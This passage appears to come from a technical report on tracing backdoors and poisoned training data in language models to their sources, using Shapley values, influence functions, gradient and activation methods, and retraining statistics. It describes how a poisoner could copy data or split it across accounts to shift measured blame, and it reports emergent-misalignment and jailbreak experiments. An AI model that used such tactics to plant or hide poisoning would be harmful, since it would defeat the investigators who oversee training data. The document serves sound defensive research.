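Shapley values can change even when no new information enters the training set. *A Marketplace for Data* describes two sellers, A and B, who have identical data and get a share of 1/2 each. If A sells a second copy under another name, each of the three identical offers gets 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total and B gets 1/3. An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the same effect with images of handwritten digits. One party copied its dataset up to four times, and with each copy its combined Shapley value rose while the honest party's fell.

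In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) found that the Banzhaf value, which averages a source's contribution over all combinations of the other sources with equal weight, doesn't reward copying under their assumptions. In the example of the two sellers, A's total stays at 1/2 after copying, but B's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although B did nothing. That drop matters a good deal if the values measure blame, though hardly at all if the aim is to stop A from overcharging.

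Han and colleagues assume that returns diminish as data accumulates and that a copy adds nothing to the original. A backdoor with a threshold breaks the first assumption, since the vendor's 200 documents do nothing alone but complete the attack once a forum has supplied 100. It may also break the second, because copies of poisoned documents may count towards the threshold of 250. If the vendor delivers its batch twice under two names and the copies count, each forum is decisive in 16 of the 120 possible orders, so its share falls from 1/6 to 2/15 and the vendor's total rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If the copies don't count, the vendor's total stays at 1/2.

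A supplier can also split its data without copying any of it. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) analyses voting systems in which parties hold different numbers of votes and a proposal needs a fixed total to pass, which is mathematically the same as the example with four sources. It shows that a party that splits in two can gain power, lose it or keep the same amount, depending on the total required. If the vendor delivers its 200 documents through two accounts of 100 each, there are five equal sources with 1/5 each. The vendor's total falls from 1/2 to 2/5, and each forum's share rises from 1/6 to 1/5. This would hurt a vendor paid according to its share, but it would help a poisoner, who would receive less of the blame.

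*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by calculating a value for each document and adding up the values for each source. The paper proves that this is the only method that meets its conditions, one of which is that a group's value must not depend on how the remaining data is grouped. With 500 equally effective documents, each is worth 1/500, so the vendor gets 2/5 and each forum 1/5, however many accounts they use.

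Copying can still change the shares under this method, though. If the vendor delivers everything twice and the copies count, it supplied 400 of 700 documents, and its share is 4/7. Investigators should therefore work out who controls which accounts, and which files are copies, before they calculate any shares.

### Why the weights cannot tell exact copies apart

All of these measures require investigators to know which source supplied which documents. If two sources hold exactly the same text, no analysis of the model can reveal which one supplied it.

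Take a poisoned document that both the vendor and a forum hold, word for word. Suppose deduplication kept one copy and nobody recorded which. The training program receives the text without its origin, so it performs the same calculations either way. If the developers shuffle the data at random, every possible set of final weights is equally likely under both explanations:

P(weights | vendor's copy) = P(weights | forum's copy)

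Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations can't change the odds between them. If the delivery records made the vendor twice as likely as the forum to be the cause before anyone examined the model, the vendor is still twice as likely afterwards.

Suppose both copies went into training, one early and one late. Because the shuffle was random, the vendor's copy was as likely to be the early one as the late one. Swapping the two origins doesn't change the probability of any order of texts, or of any trained model, so we can't tell from the model which source's copy came first. Retraining doesn't help either, because averaged over random orders, removing the vendor's copy has the same effect as removing the forum's.

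This argument is stronger than a related claim about whole datasets. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that training on different but similar data can produce the same model, so the weights alone can't prove which data a company used. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites later work that found such an exact match unrealistic, because tiny rounding errors grow during training. Rounding errors don't create this problem for exact copies, because the numbers that enter the calculation are identical whichever copy is used.

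When the record of which source supplied a document is lost, the probability that a source supplied it is different from that source's share of responsibility. If deduplication kept one of two copies and nothing favours either source, each has a 1/2 chance of having supplied the document, but they aren't each half responsible, because only one supplied it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the responsibility that a person should have expected from what they knew before acting, so each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

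### What a log of the data order adds

A log that records the source of the text at each training step resolves part of this uncertainty. It shows whether the vendor's copy was used in training and, if both copies were, which came first. If the log listed only the texts, the same document would appear twice, with no way to tell which copy came from which source.

The order in which data arrives can affect which source is a cause. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment, both throws are causes and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, Billy's throw isn't a cause. Similarly, if the company saved copies of the model during training and they show that the backdoor was complete before the vendor's data arrived, the vendor has a decent defence. But models can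 forget, and the vendor's documents may have stopped the model from forgetting the backdoor.

Without a log of the training order, the only evidence of it is a faint trace in the weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models memorize later training examples better than earlier ones. They used this to test whether one model derives from another, by checking whether its predictions correlate with the other model's training order. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. But the pattern appears only across many examples, and the results for individual examples are noisy.

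This could help investigators somewhat if the developers did not shuffle the sources together, for instance if they trained on public data first and the vendor's data later. If the model memorized many shared documents strongly, that might then point to the later source, but strong memorization of a single document would be very weak evidence.

### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

The argument from symmetry weakens when the texts differ. If the vendor's version contains an odd phrase that the forum's lacks, the model may have learned the phrase, and an investigator can test for it. The investigator can then identify the source in principle, but this may still be hard because similar texts reinforce each other.

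In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a text in the training data and tested how well they could detect from the model that it had learned the original. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.87 when each version had four tokens replaced. With about a third of the tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy. So the model's memory of one source's text may partly come from another source's version.

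Paraphrases cause trouble for attribution methods too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so that the documents that taught each fact were known exactly. As the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Both methods use gradients.

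Some of this failure comes from the methods rather than the paraphrases. When Yu and colleagues changed how the methods score individual tokens, the results improved by 35 to 72 percentage points. A simple keyword search also did well throughout because each fact involved distinctive words, which real poisoned data may lack.

### Removing every copy and ignoring fault

A company might reply that it doesn't need to know which source is at fault, since it can delete every copy and retrain the model. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar argument about unlearning, which means removing the effects of particular data from a trained model. It argues that users and developers care about what a model produces, not whose data was in the training set.

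This is mostly right for repair. In the example, the company can delete all 500 documents without deciding how to divide the blame. It should do so, because removing only the documents from the vendor and one forum would leave 200, and an attacker would need to add just 50 more. But deleting the data doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear. The same paper shows an image generator producing pictures of SpongeBob, a cartoon character absent from its training data. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is unlikely to come back by itself, but a common bad habit such as `verify=False` could easily remain in the clean code.

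Even after the company deletes the poisoned documents, its next training set may contain new poison with different wording if it keeps buying from the vendor and crawling the forums. To prevent this, the company needs to know how the documents got into each source. If the vendor collected its 200 documents from the forums, replacing the vendor would achieve little while the attacker could still post there.

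Fault also matters for liability. If the company wants the vendor to pay for part of the damage, the two must agree whether the vendor's data was a cause and how much it contributed. Leave-one-out would let the vendor argue that the backdoor would have formed without its data, and the same argument would apply to each forum.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his definition of causation with Richard Wright's legal test, which avoids this result. Under that test, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The vendor and any one forum form such a set, and neither is enough alone, so all four sources count as causes. The test doesn't provide percentages, and a Shapley value can at most suggest them. The Shapley value doesn't account for whether the vendor planted the documents, skipped its checks or was itself deceived.

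## Estimating influence from gradients and internal activations

To divide responsibility between the vendor and the forums, investigators need to know how the model would behave without certain data, but few have the resources to find out by retraining. Testing each of the 80,020 files behind the coding assistant would take 80,020 extra training runs, or about nine years on one machine at an hour per run. With larger models, even a few runs take a lot of compute. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested only one behaviour of a 7-billion-parameter model by retraining, because every test meant repeating a full stage of its post-training.

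Investigators therefore estimate influence from a model they already have. Most methods use gradients, while others compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were removed from its training data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed this approach for machine learning models in 2017.

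Start with a model whose training has finished, so that its average loss on the training data is as low as possible. At that point the gradients of the training examples cancel out. If one of the *n* examples disappears, the others no longer balance, and the weights settle somewhere new. How far they move depends on the missing example's gradient and on the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights change. The curvature is a matrix, called the Hessian or H, with a row and a column for every weight:

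change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the training example

Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement in directions where the loss has high curvature, because moving the weights far in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the remaining examples. The weights move further in flat directions.

The last step uses the gradient of the bad output to convert this movement into a change in that output's loss. Multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, an operation called the dot product, gives

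influence ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the bad output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example)

A positive result means that the loss on the bad output would be higher without the example. The model would be less likely to produce that output, so the example promoted it.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that this derivation assumes the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network. The matrix is also too large to use directly, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. *LoRIF* describes the usual substitute, an approximate curvature matrix built from the training gradients, with a small constant, λ, added to its diagonal to keep the inverse stable.

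### TracIn

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the course of training and needs no curvature matrix. Each training step on an example also lowers the loss on the bad output, by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these amounts over training gives the example's score. Since nobody keeps the model from every step, the calculation uses a few saved copies, called checkpoints:

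score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate / batch size) × (gradient of the bad output) · (gradient of the training example)

TracIn has two versions. The original credits an example only for the training steps that used it, so two identical documents can get different scores because one came up earlier. The difference can be very large. In an experiment by Hammoudeh and Lowd, the median loss on a set of inserted images varied by seven orders of magnitude during a single pass through the data. The second version, TracInCP, scores every example at every checkpoint, so identical copies always get the same score. This is better for an investigation, since nothing in the model could distinguish the copies.

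### The bias against well-learned examples

An example that the model already predicts well has a small loss and usually a small gradient, so all these methods give it a low score. Planted examples often fall into this group. They resemble one another and the model learns them quickly, so each one seems unimportant once the model has learned the same pattern from the others.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the bad output has the gradient (3, 4), and the loss curves twice as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

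| File | Gradient | Dot product | With curvature | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 2.05 | 1.0 |
| Clean file A | (4, 0) | 12 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Clean file B | (0, 3) | 12 | 12 | 0.8 |

The two clean files tie on the plain dot product. Correcting for curvature halves the score of file A, whose gradient is nonzero only for the first weight. The planted file ranks last with or without the correction, although its gradient points in the same direction as the bad output's. If the training set contained twenty such planted files, their dot products would add up to 50, more than the clean files' total of 24, but each would still rank below both clean files.

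Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this bias by dividing each gradient by its own length before multiplying, so that only its direction matters. They call this renormalisation. The result is the cosine similarity in the last column, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. Applying the correction to TracInCP gives a method called GAS.

The first test of renormalisation was deliberately easy. Image classifiers learned to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. These models classified every new zero as an aeroplane, whereas models trained without the added images split new zeros about evenly between the two classes. The added images were plainly the cause, yet none of the four standard methods consistently placed them among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked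 photographs of frogs highest. After renormalisation, all four methods ranked the zeros first.

GAS also did well against four published attacks on speech, image and text models. In the text attack, it almost perfectly identified the 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 clean ones. But the largest model in these tests had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Renormalisation discards the gradient's length, even though a longer gradient moves the weights further. Cosine similarity measures how closely an example's gradient aligns with that of the bad output, but it can't be used to predict how much the output would change without the example.

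### Storing a million gradients

A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one for every training example is impractical. Random projection makes the gradients smaller. Each layer's gradient is a table with a row for each of the layer's outputs and a column for each input. Multiplying this table on both sides by fixed random matrices reduces it to, say, 32 rows and 32 columns and, on average, preserves the dot products between gradients.

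*LoRIF* compresses the small table further by approximating it as the product of one column and one row, so a table of 1,024 numbers can be stored as 64. The approximation loses detail, but for the same amount of storage, approximating a larger table gave better attributions than storing a smaller one exactly. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most and treats all the others alike.

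The savings matter because these systems spend most of their time reading stored gradients. An earlier method, LoGRA, took 211 seconds to explain 1,000 outputs of a small model with 233,000 training examples, and 96% of that time went to loading gradients. Storing one column and one row per table cut the total time to 11 seconds, and the simplified curvature cut it to 7. The researchers also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

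Reddy and colleagues simplified the method again in SimpleLoRIF, which drops the curvature correction because they need only a ranking, not an estimate of how much the loss would change. It also computes gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks, the stacked units that process the text one after another. Using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters and eight H100 processors, they computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour and 1 minute.

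### Insecure code, harmful advice and the meaning of AUC

Gradients can connect training examples to outputs that share no words with them. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may start to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues collected such answers from two fine-tuned models, one Qwen and one Mistral. They scored each of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar its gradient was, on average, to those of the harmful answers.

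The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

With an AUC of 0.604, the secure example gets the higher score in about four pairs out of ten. A high score is therefore poor evidence against any single example, and it is even weaker evidence when planted files are rare. Suppose the scores of planted and clean files follow bell curves of equal width, and an investigator flags every file that scores above 99% of the clean ones. About 2.5% of the planted files would also be flagged. Among 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones, the investigator would flag 800 clean files and, on average, half a planted one. A flagged file would then have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being planted, compared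 with 1 in 4,000 for a file picked at random. Even with an AUC of 0.865, the investigator would catch only four or five of the planted files and would still flag 800 clean ones.

The same score is better evidence about a group of documents than about a single one. With 6,000 examples on each side, chance would rarely move the AUC more than 0.01 away from 0.5, so the connection in the Qwen model is real. An investigator could therefore learn something by averaging the scores of 200 documents from one vendor, provided the documents don't share some harmless trait that shifts all their scores in the same direction.

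Similarity alone doesn't show that the examples caused the behaviour, so Reddy and colleagues used retraining in a second experiment. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They attacked each model by adding a specially tuned string of characters to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

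| Model | All data | Top 20% by gradient removed | Worst 20% by language-model judge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The removed examples, as a group, therefore weakened the models' safety. But the group contains nearly 188,000 examples that no attacker planted, and the experiment can't show which of them contributed.

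### Comparing activations

Xiao and Aranguri search by comparing activations, without using gradients. They studied OLMo 2, an open model that its developers had fine-tuned on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, and training steers the model towards the response marked as better. Afterwards the model still refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, followed the request. On 120 prompts of this kind, it complied 7.6% of the time.

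To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers fed a harmful answer and a refusal for each of 150 prompts into the model as it was before preference training. They averaged the activations in one layer over each response and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these differences, which they call a probing vector, represents the change from refusing to complying. They calculated the same kind of difference between the better and worse responses in every preference pair and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probing vector.

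They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one from a language model that judged how toxic the responses were. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the preference training and measured how often the model complied.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing vector | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
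| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random choice | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

The $30 doesn't cover building the probing vector, for which the researchers generated hundreds of responses to each of 8,000 prompts. But the gradient method would share that expense because it used the same 150 prompts.

Removing pairs by any of the three rankings beat removing them at random at every size, which is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour. Many of these pairs were labelling errors. The developers had used another language model to grade the responses, and it had sometimes rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

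It is less clear which ranking is best. The probing vector did worst of the three when only 3,000 pairs were removed and best at 30,000, while the gradient ranking got worse between 12,000 and 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisier for examples that differ more from the target. Some of the pattern may also be due to chance, since their error margins reflect differences between prompts but not between training runs.

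Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs, so that the refusal became the better response, reduced compliance to 1.7%, a drop of 78%. This slightly overstates the benefit of the ranking, because swapping 30,000 randomly chosen pairs also reduced compliance, to 5.0%. Swapping the top-ranked pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%.

The study also traces the examples to their sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the dataset records which model wrote each one. Xiao and Aranguri counted how often each model's preferred responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs and removed all the data from the four most over-represented models. With a variant of their ranking, this reduced compliance to 1.2%, a lower rate than any removal or swap of individual pairs achieved. They could not have identified those four models from the ranking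 without the record of authorship.

### When the methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give reason to think that a different method might accuse a different supplier. They compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents in each case.

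Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and those based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on text-comparison models. Rankings within a family agreed only moderately. The pattern barely changed across base models, so it isn't specific to one of them.

The methods agreed more on a narrower question. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% matched a method based on shared words with one based on a text-comparison model. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this agreement may explain why quite different methods have performed similarly in earlier practical tests.

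Even those percentages may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would count as agreeing perfectly. That may not matter much for filtering data, but an investigator needs to distinguish a file that promoted the bad output from one that worked against it.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, because this study didn't retrain any model without the top-ranked documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit the disagreement by trying several methods and presenting the one that supports the desired claim. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results and by publishing the rankings from the other methods.

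### Finding the document behind an answer

Sometimes investigators want to know which training document led a model to make a particular statement, such as a false claim about a company. A method can appear to do this well just by matching names and phrases. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test on which such matching works badly. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine models on the articles and rewritten versions of them. The collection also contains misleading near matches, which keep an article's topic, name and style but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions.

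Each method ranked the documents that might support a model's answer. Recall@10 measures the share of answers with at least one correct document in the top ten. The best ordinary search method for each case achieved 37.3% on average. A method that combined text search with activations achieved 42.3%, although nearly all the benefit of the combination came from the text search. A small network that Li and colleagues trained specifically for the task achieved 52.2%.

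The trained network learned from answers whose sources were known, which an investigator may not have. It found a correct document for 77.2% of questions that asked about a fact plainly, but only 17.7% of those that approached it indirectly. Every question had its answer somewhere in the collection, so the test doesn't show whether a method would detect that the true source was missing. In a real case the source may well be missing, for example because a vendor has deleted its files.

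Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't definitively show that it caused the answer. They didn't test causation by retraining the models without the top-ranked articles. Their scoring also counts a rewritten version of the right article as correct. That suits a reader who wants to check a fact, but an investigator may have to choose between a forum post and a vendor's paraphrase of it, and this scoring would accept either.

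## How randomness in training changes what an example does

Even retraining a model without a suspect file can mislead, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. If a company retrains once without the file and the backdoor disappears, it can't tell whether the missing file or chance made the difference.

### Where the randomness comes from

Before training starts, a program sets the model's weights to random numbers. It also shuffles the training data, which determines the order of the examples and which ones share a batch. Both steps use a random-number generator, so starting it from the same number, called the seed, repeats them.

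Two training runs with the same seed can still diverge, because the seed doesn't control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order matters because computers round every result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides long sums among many units and may combine their results in a different order each time, unless the developer uses software that keeps the order fixed.

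The order of the training data can change how important an example appears. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the same handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images. One of those images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the data order, in a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss across runs was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects had been independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five models, but the pattern agrees with earlier work that found a small disturbance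 is enough to produce most of the variation between runs. Rounding differences might therefore change the final loss almost as much as a new data order.

A dataset thus produces a distribution of possible models, and the deployed model is one draw from it. How much the draws differ depends on what is measured. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights varied. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 new small models with different seeds. Most runs followed a similar course, but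 a few were outliers.

Chance during pre-training can also affect fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with seven pre-training seeds and fourteen fine-tuning seeds for each. The pre-training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. Further runs paired the starting weights from one seed with the data order from another. A seed's original result predicted almost nothing about how its weights or data order would perform in a new pairing. An investigator who only repeats fine-tuning from the same base model may therefore see just a small part of the variation.

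### The average run and the run that happened

An investigator can ask what a file does on average over many training runs, or what it did in the run that produced the deployed model. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom show why no analysis of the data alone can fully answer the second question while the randomness remains. The average squared error of any prediction about a retrained model has two parts:

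average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better method can reduce the first part, but no method can change the second, because the dataset doesn't determine the outcome of the random draw.

The average effect of a vendor's files across training runs can be quite different from their effect in one particular run. Suppose a backdoor forms in 60% of runs with the files and in 40% of runs without them, so the average effect is 20 percentage points. If the backdoor formed in the deployed model, it is a separate question whether it would also have formed in that run, with the same starting weights and data order, without the vendor's files.

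If 60% of runs produce the backdoor with the files and 40% produce it without them, the files made the difference in somewhere between one third and all of the runs that ended with a backdoor. The share is one third if every run that produces the backdoor without the files also produces it with them, because the files then made the difference in 20 of every 60 such runs. If no run would produce the backdoor both with and without the files, they made the difference in all 60. Retraining thousands of models with fresh seeds would only confirm the two percentages, and the range would stay as wide.

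Incident investigators need to know what an example did in the training run that produced the harmful model. The example's average effect across training runs matters more for prevention, because the company's next model will come from a new run with different randomness.

### An early test against noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh questioned whether the effect of a single example stands out from the randomness of training in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). They treated both the trained model and an example's influence on it as random variables. They trained on 150 images of three handwritten digits, tested on 900, and examined all 135,000 pairs of one training and one test image.

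In one experiment, researchers compared 50 models trained with each training image to 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of five checkpoints from each of ten training runs. The researchers then used a t-test to compare the image's average effect with the variation between models. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the image made no difference. An effect is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

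| Model | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Batches | 0.025 |
| Two-layer network | Starting weights | 0.331 |
| Three-layer network | Batches | 0.370 |
| Vision transformer tuned with LoRA | Batches | 0.786 |

With the small network and fixed starting weights, most images had a detectable effect. Varying the starting weights or using a more complex model made the effect indistinguishable from noise. The transformer is much larger, but LoRA trained only about 600,000 of its weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer network had. The number of trained weights therefore can't explain the rise from 0.370 to 0.786.

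The last figure, 0.786, suggests that the test is miscalibrated, because the p-values of a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if an image had no effect. The rise is therefore more informative than the exact values. These results are from 2023 and used tiny datasets that nobody had poisoned, so they don't show how noisy the measured effect of a coordinated attack on a language model would be.

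When the starting weights varied, the cosine similarity between gradients was far steadier than the effect it was supposed to estimate, with a mean p-value of 0.003 compared with 0.331 for actual retraining. This still matters for the gradient methods in use today, because an investigator who gets the same ranking from several models can't conclude from that alone that the top-ranked files have a reliable effect. Some pairs of images did show a reliable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only in such cases.

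### When the average barely moves

Even a precise average can hide what an example does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore compare the whole distribution of outcomes with and without it. Let X be the measured behaviour of a model trained on everything and Y the behaviour of a model trained without the example. Distributional influence is a measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y, and it can take several forms:

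- Mean influence is the average of X minus the average of Y.
- Variance influence is the variance of Y minus the variance of X.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest distance, as a root mean square, that the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the attack success rate is 50% in all four runs that include a certain file, and 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% in four runs without it. Both averages are 50%, so the mean influence is zero. The variance is 0 with the file and 1,000 without it, so the variance influence is 1,000. Turning one set of results into the other requires moves of 40, 20, 20 and 40 points. The root mean square of these moves gives a Wasserstein influence of about 32 points.

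Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they trained networks to fit a curve through a few dozen artificial data points. Removing one point, x₃₀, shifted the average prediction at a test location the most. Removing another, x₃₁, shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. This gave x₃₁ the largest Wasserstein influence, which an investigator who looked only at averages would have overlooked.

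A file with a mean influence near zero may therefore still have determined the outcome of the deployed run. But the Wasserstein form gives only a distance, so it can't distinguish a file that promoted the backdoor from one that suppressed it. It also describes the whole population of runs rather than the deployed run specifically.

The same work also strengthens the case for the ordinary influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, that following an example's effect through every training step gives nearly the same answer as the influence function once training has gone on long enough. In a small test on predicting the strength of concrete, the two results had a correlation of about 90%. The researchers conclude that leaving out one example is a valid test but a very noisy one, because the change is so small that detecting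 it takes many runs.

### How many training runs a test needs

A standard formula gives the number. Investigators train one group of models on everything and another without the suspect data. Each group is called an arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level, they need roughly

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs ÷ true effect)²

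Suppose a planted file raises the attack success rate by 1 percentage point on average, and the rate has a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs. Detecting that effect at the 5% significance level with 80% power takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5/1)² = 392 runs with the file and 392 without it, or 784 runs to test one file. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power.

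CodeTracer flagged about 46 files in the simplest attack. Testing each of them would take 18,424 runs, divided among 46 arms that each leave out a different file and one shared arm that includes everything. At an hour per run, that is about two years on one machine. Even then, one or two of the 26 clean files among those flagged would probably appear to matter by chance.

Removing many files at once helps enormously, because the number of runs falls with the square of the effect. If each file contributes 1 point and the contributions add up, the formula gives:

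| Files removed together | Effect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 392 |
| 5 | 5 points | 16 |
| 10 | 10 points | 4 |
| 20 | 20 points | 1 |

The last two figures are too low in practice, because investigators also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. About six and three runs per arm, respectively, would be safer. Testing a whole source still takes well under a hundredth as many runs as testing one of its files.

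The contrast is even greater with a strong backdoor. The coding assistant's backdoor worked on 89% of prompts. If removing all 20 planted files cuts this to almost nothing, the change is nearly 18 standard deviations, which would be obvious from a single pair of runs. If removing one file lowers the rate by only 0.1 points because the other 19 remain, detecting the change takes 39,200 runs per arm. So a company might easily prove that a source caused the backdoor but never be able to prove that any one of its files did.

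In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind without an attacker. They trained small language models on web text mixed with four types of arithmetic text, then continued training with one type removed. They ran each condition three times. Without the worked examples, the models solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of text at random. Three runs are enough to detect a gap that large. Removing the written-out verbal procedures gave an average of about 144, and three runs are too few to tell whether a difference of four problems is real.

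The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption, and real values vary a lot. The three averages in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so a few runs would be enough to detect a 1-point effect. But averaging over many tests smooths out fluctuations, so the success rate of one attack probably varies more.

Investigators can sometimes use fewer runs if they train models with and without the data in pairs that share a seed. If the two outcomes in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, about 39 pairs are enough to detect the 1-point effect. This works only if the two runs stay close together. If removing a file disturbs training as much as a new shuffle would, the correlation disappears and pairing no longer reduces the number of runs needed.

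### Estimating the difference from one run

*F-INE* also defines influence by comparing training with and without some data, but calculating its score doesn't require hundreds of training runs. Suppose someone trains a model on either the full dataset or the dataset without a group of examples, S. An observer has to guess which dataset was used from a measurement of the model. If the observer can't do better than chance, S made no detectable difference.

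The observer can wrongly conclude that S was missing, with probability α, or wrongly conclude that it was included, with probability β. Being more careful about one mistake makes the other more likely. If the measurements with and without S follow two bell curves of equal width, a single number describes this whole trade-off:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so μ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is about 2 if both error rates are 16%, and 0 if both are 50%. The sign of μ shows the direction of the influence.

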